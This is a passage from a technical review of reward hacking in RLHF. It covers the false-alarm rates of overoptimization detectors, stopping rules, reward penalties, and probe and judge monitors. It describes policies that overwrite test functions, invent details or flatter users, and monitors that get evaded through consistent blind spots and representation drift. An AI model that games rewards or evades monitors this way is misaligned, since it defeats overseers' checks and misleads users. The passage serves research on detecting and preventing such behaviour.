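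Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the size of the policy's gradient correlates with the accuracy of the learned reward model during RLHF. In a separate run on math problems, where a language model judge supplied the reward, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge and true reward collapsed.

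Their explanation is that many exploits sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the answer produces a large change in score. Suppose that the gold reward can differ by at most $L\delta$ between two answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other. If the proxy scores differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. With $P$ as the probability that two answers sampled from the policy form such a pair, they prove that

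$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences between the policy's answers than the gold reward would. If 10% of pairs consist of nearby answers that differ by at most 0.5 in gold reward but by more than 3 in proxy reward, the excess loss is at least 0.022 nats. A separate step links sharp peaks to the policy's weights, but it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses from a list of tokens.

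GRIFT's fingerprints keep only a gradient's direction and discard its size. In the GRIFT experiments, the size barely differed between hacked and honest responses, averaging 0.23 and 0.24 at step 5 of the math run, for example. This doesn't contradict the results from Ackermann and colleagues, because they use the gradient of the reward that training maximizes, while GRIFT's gradients show how to make a particular response more likely.

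Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only sharp errors, not regions where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. Gradual overoptimization may involve these flat regions. If a reward model gives slightly too much credit for each additional sentence, neighboring answers get similar scores, and the policy can drift a long way without reaching a sharp peak.

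## False alarms, stopping rules and penalties in use

Most studies of these signals test whether a signal correlates with quality. A developer who uses a signal to decide when to stop runs also needs to know how many of its alarms will be false. This depends partly on factors outside the detector, such as how many runs overoptimize and how often the developer checks.

### How many alarms are correct

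Suppose a detector catches 90% of overoptimized runs and fires on 5% of healthy ones. If 20 runs in 100 overoptimize, it flags 18 of them and 4 of the 80 healthy runs, so about 82% of its alarms are correct. If only 5 runs in 100 overoptimize, it flags an average of 4.5 of them and 4.75 healthy runs, and precision falls to about 49%. With $b$ as the share of runs that overoptimize, $r$ as recall and $f$ as the false-alarm rate,

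$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

Developers seldom know $b$, and it can change with the training data. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coding problems with a loophole in the tests, using ten random seeds per setting. Without monitoring, all ten runs on hard problems and six of the ten on easier problems ended in reward hacking.

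When overoptimization is rare, a useful detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. If 5% of runs overoptimize, a detector with 90% recall can fire on at most about 1.2% of healthy runs for 80% of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets this standard takes about 250 healthy runs without a false alarm. For the self-internalization gap, the strong-judge experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues provide two healthy runs without a false alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

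AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.86, fewer than a third of the alarms would be correct if 5% of cases were bad. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used AUROC in an early benchmark in 2022, in which a detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one to decide whether the unknown policy is misaligned. Their policies acted in simulated environments and were not language models, so the benchmark is more useful here for framing the task than for estimating error rates.

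### Checking at every checkpoint

The chance of at least one false alarm during a run grows with the number of checkpoints tested. A test that fires on 1% of healthy checkpoints, applied at 50 independent checkpoints, fires at least once in about 39% of healthy runs. To keep that rate at 5%, the developer would need a test that fires on about 0.1% of healthy checkpoints.

Another remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. The table assumes 50 independent checkpoints and a test that fires on 5% of healthy ones. The last two columns give the average number of checkpoints from the start of overoptimization to the alarm. They compare a strong signal, which fires at 90% of checkpoints once overoptimization begins, with a weak one, which fires at 50%.

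| Consecutive alarms required | Healthy runs with a false alarm | Wait with strong signal | Wait with weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 11% | 2.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 3.7 | 14 |

Requiring a second alarm removes most false alarms. It adds little more than one checkpoint to the wait when the signal is strong, but triples the wait when the signal is weak.

Neighboring checkpoints are correlated. If a policy adopts a harmless new layout that is an outlier for the reward model, the signal will probably fire at the next two checkpoints as well. Waiting for three alarms in a row would then delay the false alarm without preventing it. Signals that climb throughout training, such as KL divergence or energy loss, have the same problem, because they usually stay above the threshold once they pass it, whether or not the run is healthy.

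### The cost of stopping early or late

Whether an alarm is good enough to act on depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let $C_{\text{early}}$ be the cost of stopping a healthy run and $C_{\text{late}}$ the cost of letting an overoptimized one continue. Stopping is the better choice if the probability that the alarm is correct exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{early}}}{C_{\text{early}} + C_{\text{late}}}.$$

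If stopping a healthy run is three times as bad as letting an overoptimized one continue, stopping is justified only when the probability of overoptimization is above 75%. An alarm from a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would meet that threshold if 20% of runs overoptimize, but not if 5% do.

Stopping too early may well do more harm than stopping too late, because quality often rises faster before its peak than it falls afterwards. In the weak-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, stopping 50 steps before the peak would have lost 0.014 points of panel reward, and stopping 200 steps after it would have lost 0.019, so each step early lost about three times as much as each step late.

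A developer who saves everything needed to resume training can undo an early stop, just as they can go back to an earlier checkpoint after a late one. This suggests using an alarm to pause a run, then collecting labels before deciding whether to continue. In the example where 5% of runs overoptimize, the detector raises about nine alarms per 100 runs. At Gao and colleagues' estimate of 2,500 comparisons per checkpoint, checking every alarm would take about 23,000 comparisons, while checking all 50 checkpoints of all 100 runs would take 12.5 million. So even a detector whose alarms are wrong half the time can save a lot of labeling, although it will still miss some overoptimized runs.

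### EvalStop's two-decline rule

Zhang and colleagues are unusual in reporting error rates for a stopping rule, EvalStop, which runs on a platform where many customers share processors. EvalStop counts how many times in a row a training job's evaluation score has fallen. When an RLHF job reaches two, EvalStop stops it, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs.

These scores come from downstream evaluations, such as benchmarks or win rates on held-out comparisons, so EvalStop isn't a label-free signal. It is a useful comparison because it shows how well a simple rule can do with a direct but noisy measure of quality.

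All the results for EvalStop come from a simulator. Each workload in the main experiment had 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs, and the simulator evaluated each RLHF run every 15% of its planned length. In overoptimized runs the score fell by 0.1 to 0.3 after its peak, while in healthy runs it kept rising, apart from random noise. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the overoptimized runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. Zhang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

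That rate appears to include other fine-tuning jobs, as does the rate for the baseline that stops every RLHF run at 65% progress. The baseline's rate therefore equals the share of healthy jobs that were RLHF runs. The fourth column of the table uses that share to recalculate EvalStop's rate, assuming that EvalStop falsely stopped only RLHF runs.

| RLHF runs that overoptimize | EvalStop precision | False alarms, as reported | False alarms, healthy RLHF runs only | Precision of stopping at 65% |
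|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 95.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 57.1% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 78.1% |

The fixed rule's precision falls to 20% when few runs overoptimize. EvalStop does much better, but precision always depends on both detection quality and how common overoptimization is, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they attribute EvalStop's precision to detection quality alone. If 5% of runs overoptimized and EvalStop's error rates stayed the same as in the first row, about 63% of its stops would be correct.

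When the rule required one decline, it stopped 127 runs on average. Only about 92 runs were overoptimizing, so at least 35 of these stops were false. Requiring three declines cut the number of stops to 57, so the rule missed at least 35 overoptimized runs. When it required four, it hardly ever stopped a run, because a run that peaks 55% to 75% of the way through has few evaluations left.

More frequent evaluation leaves more time to react. When the simulator evaluated runs after every 5% of their length instead of every 15%, the share of computing time that jobs spent past their peak fell from 26.9% to 17.6%. But with more evaluations, noise is more likely to produce two declines in a row, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how the false-alarm rate changed.

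The rule would also fire often on runs whose quality levels off, which never happens in the simulator's healthy RLHF runs. If true quality is constant and the noise is independent, three successive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, one of which is two declines in a row. The chance of at least one such sequence is just over a half in six evaluations and about 97% in 20. Stopping a run that has leveled off doesn't reduce quality and saves computing time, so the rule may suit a platform operator, but a researcher couldn't conclude from the stop that the policy had overoptimized.

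Noise in the scores can make EvalStop miss overoptimized runs and stop healthy ones. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it made no mistakes. At 0.05, it caught 88.9% of overoptimized runs and, by the same recalculation, stopped 11% of healthy RLHF runs. At 0.12, the figures were 69.6% and 22%. If the score were a win rate, a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,500 comparisons per checkpoint, and 0.05 would take about 100. Zhang and colleagues warn that noise may be correlated between checkpoints in real runs, which would probably cause more false alarms.

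Only one detector in the comparison uses a signal from training. It stops a run when the training loss improves by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It caught 38% of overoptimized runs, and 57% of its stops were correct, as expected from stopping RLHF runs at random. The simulator more or less guarantees this result, because it makes the loss level off at similar times in healthy and overoptimized runs. This result provides little evidence about KL divergence, disagreement or energy loss, which the simulator doesn't model. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on recorded data from real training runs.

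### Subtracting the signal from the reward

Instead of stopping a run, a developer can subtract the signal from the reward. The signal then falls whether the policy stops using the exploit or continues it in a form the signal doesn't detect, so the developer needs a separate measure of quality to tell which has happened.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a penalty called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularization). It uses a special reward model, InfoRM, whose training objective pushes information irrelevant to human preferences out of its latent space. The new reward is

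$$R_{\mathrm{IBL}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,D_M(x,y),$$

where $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the response from the starting policy's responses in that latent space, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Miao and colleagues turned energy loss into a penalty in a similar way, in a method called EPPO (energy loss-aware PPO). Before training, they record the final-layer energy loss of the starting policy's response to each prompt. During training the reward is

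$$R_{\mathrm{EPPO}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\mathrm{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\mathrm{policy}}(x)\big|.$$

Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies to a fall in energy loss as well as a rise.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred responses from policies trained with each penalty. The first figure is wins, the second is losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The prompts come from Anthropic's test sets for helpfulness and harmlessness.

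| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| IBL against InfoRM without a penalty (Llama2-7B) | 28% to 24% | 39% to 16% |
| IBL against InfoRM with a KL penalty (Llama2-7B) | 57% to 13% | 30% to 24% |
| EPPO against ordinary PPO (Llama3-8B) | 76% to 7% | 78% to 10% |
| EPPO against PPO with a KL penalty (Llama3-8B) | 59% to 11% | 46% to 21% |

IBL added little on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone removed the late decline in win rate. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's win rate still fell somewhat late in training, and adding IBL stabilized it. The benefit was smaller when helpfulness prompts outnumbered harmlessness prompts two to one, a mixture that tends to cause less hacking. In that setting, the policy trained with IBL won 28.5% of harmlessness comparisons with the unpenalized policy and lost 19.8%.

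EPPO's advantage over a KL penalty varied. With Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts, EPPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 34%. But its win rate against the starting policy did not fall late in training, whereas ordinary PPO's did.

By GPT-4's judgment, neither penalty reduced quality, and both usually improved it. GPT-4 also labeled fewer responses as hacked. These labels don't depend on either penalized quantity, so they are some evidence that the policies stopped using the exploits and didn't just hide them. The labels cover only familiar kinds of hacking. If a new exploit produced responses that GPT-4 judged to be better, both measures would count it as an improvement, and neither study had a gold reward model that might have caught it.

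### Whether the penalized signal still works

The share of responses that InfoRM's outlier detector flags, called MOP, stayed low throughout training with IBL. But IBL penalizes the same Mahalanobis distance that the detector uses to flag responses, so a low MOP isn't independent evidence that hacking had stopped. One could test whether the detector still worked by having GPT-4 or human raters label responses from the model after IBL training, then checking how many of the hacked ones it flagged. If the penalty worked, few responses will be hacked, so the test needs a large sample.

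Energy loss has the same problem, since EPPO is designed to keep it low. But Miao and colleagues also checked responses in InfoRM's latent space, which EPPO does not penalize, and found far fewer outliers than with ordinary PPO. That is better evidence against overoptimization than a low energy loss, although both signals may miss the same fluent but misleading answers.

Energy loss could in principle fall without any change in the text. Many language models, including the Llama models, normalize the last layer's output before turning it into token probabilities. If training changed the scale of that output before normalization, its L1 norm would change but the probabilities would stay nearly the same. Miao and colleagues don't report a test for this. One could run the same responses through the starting policy and the trained policy and compare the energy losses.

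Coste and colleagues' ensemble penalty leaves a similar doubt, since it kept the variance nearly flat without fully preventing overoptimization.

### Probes and judges as penalties

Wong and colleagues tested what happens to a monitor when a policy is trained against it. In their coding task, the policy could earn the reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and every response had a correct label for comparison. One monitor was a probe on the policy's activations, trained on data from other tasks, with its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. The other was a larger language model that judged the policy's answers. When either monitor flagged an answer, the policy lost reward.

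Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and task performance suffered too. The researchers measured performance by closing the loophole and counting how many problems the trained policy solved. It ended slightly below its starting level with the probe and slightly above it with the judge, but in both cases far below that of a policy trained without the loophole.

The reward values help explain when a penalty can work. Passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flagged answer loses 3. A hack that always passes therefore earns 3.5 points before the penalty, and an average of 0.8 if the monitor catches 90% of hacks. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns an average of 1.55 points before the penalty. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, that average falls to 1.25, which is still more than the hack earns. With a 5% false-positive rate,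 honest attempts average 1.4 points, so they earn more than hacks only if the monitor catches more than 70% of hacks.

A monitor that passes this test before training may fail it later, because training favors the hacks that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues compared real monitors, a probe and a judge, with simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training, because the policy could learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones.

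With the probe, this happened in two stages. The policy first moved toward hacks that the probe had always tended to miss. Later, the activations changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's activations. Wong and colleagues call this difference representation drift, and it averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1. A developer can calculate it without gold labels by running the responses through a frozen copy of the original model. A large negative value would be a reason to stop trusting the probe.

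Even a penalty that prevents hacking can damage the monitor. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs of the same task. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, no run ended in hacking and there was no drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, which means the probe had become less reliable for catching any later hacking.

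Checking with a second monitor gives only partial protection. In three runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses. A stronger judge used for occasional checks may therefore share the weaknesses that the policy has learned to exploit.

### Weaker pressure and better monitors

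Making the penalty larger did not solve the problem. Across the versions Wong and colleagues tried, penalties that made up more of the reward suppressed hacking more often but were also associated with more drift in the probes. In the most severe version, which scaled the penalty with the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only incorrect answers.

They also tried dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. This brought no benefit with the judge. With the probe it eliminated drift, but the policy could still learn the hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

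The experiments on two further tasks combined several changes: a lower alarm threshold, easier problems, and either a more capable judge or a probe that only screened responses. One task was a medical chat in which the policy earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The other was writing biographies, where the policy could gain by inventing details. The table gives the change in percentage points relative to training without a monitor.

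| Task and monitor | Change in hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 |

In the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking to the rate of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge caused no measurable drop. The probe did poorly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during policy training, compared with 68% of those in its own training data.

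The lower threshold produces more false positives, which Wong and colleagues recommend accepting. Accepting them makes sense for a penalty, because a mistake affects the reward for one answer among thousands. The same threshold could be a bad choice for stopping runs, where one false alarm can end a healthy run.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports more encouraging results for probes. In its reinforcement-learning experiments, penalizing a probe's score could suppress reward hacking while preserving honest performance. The original probe remained largely reliable when the score only changed the reward, so that training made low-scoring responses more likely. When gradients also flowed through the score, which lets training directly change the activations behind a given response, the probe deteriorated substantially,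 even when hacking had stopped.

Wong and colleagues saw drift even though their penalty changed only the reward, so keeping gradients out of the probe does not always prevent drift. According to the Goodfire researchers, one reason is that the policy's activations still change with every update, so the probe is applied to a different network from the one it was trained on. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, they computed the penalty from the activations of a frozen copy of the initial policy. At the same level of usefulness, the trained policy's answers were less harmful than when the researchers kept updating the probes, and the policy was easier to monitor.

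When a probe had stopped working, training a new linear probe on the changed activations usually restored detection. This requires labeled examples of the behavior, so a developer who chose the signal because there were no labels can't refit it this way, and may not notice that it needs refitting.

### What developers report from real runs

Developers have published much less about monitoring their own production runs. Wong and colleagues cite several reports by OpenAI and Anthropic of reward hacking in frontier models, including sycophancy and cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. These reports show that the problem occurs outside small experiments, but a list of known cases can't show how many cases a monitor missed or how many healthy runs it flagged.

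The most detailed public account is probably OpenAI's May 2025 explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers who tried the model before launch felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the update. OpenAI also wrote that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

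OpenAI gave no error rate for any of these checks. No developer appears to have published the false-alarm rate or the recall of a label-free signal on its production runs. The testers' unease about GPT-4o turned out to be justified, but OpenAI had little basis for weighing it against favorable test results without a record of how often testers had worried about updates that were fine.
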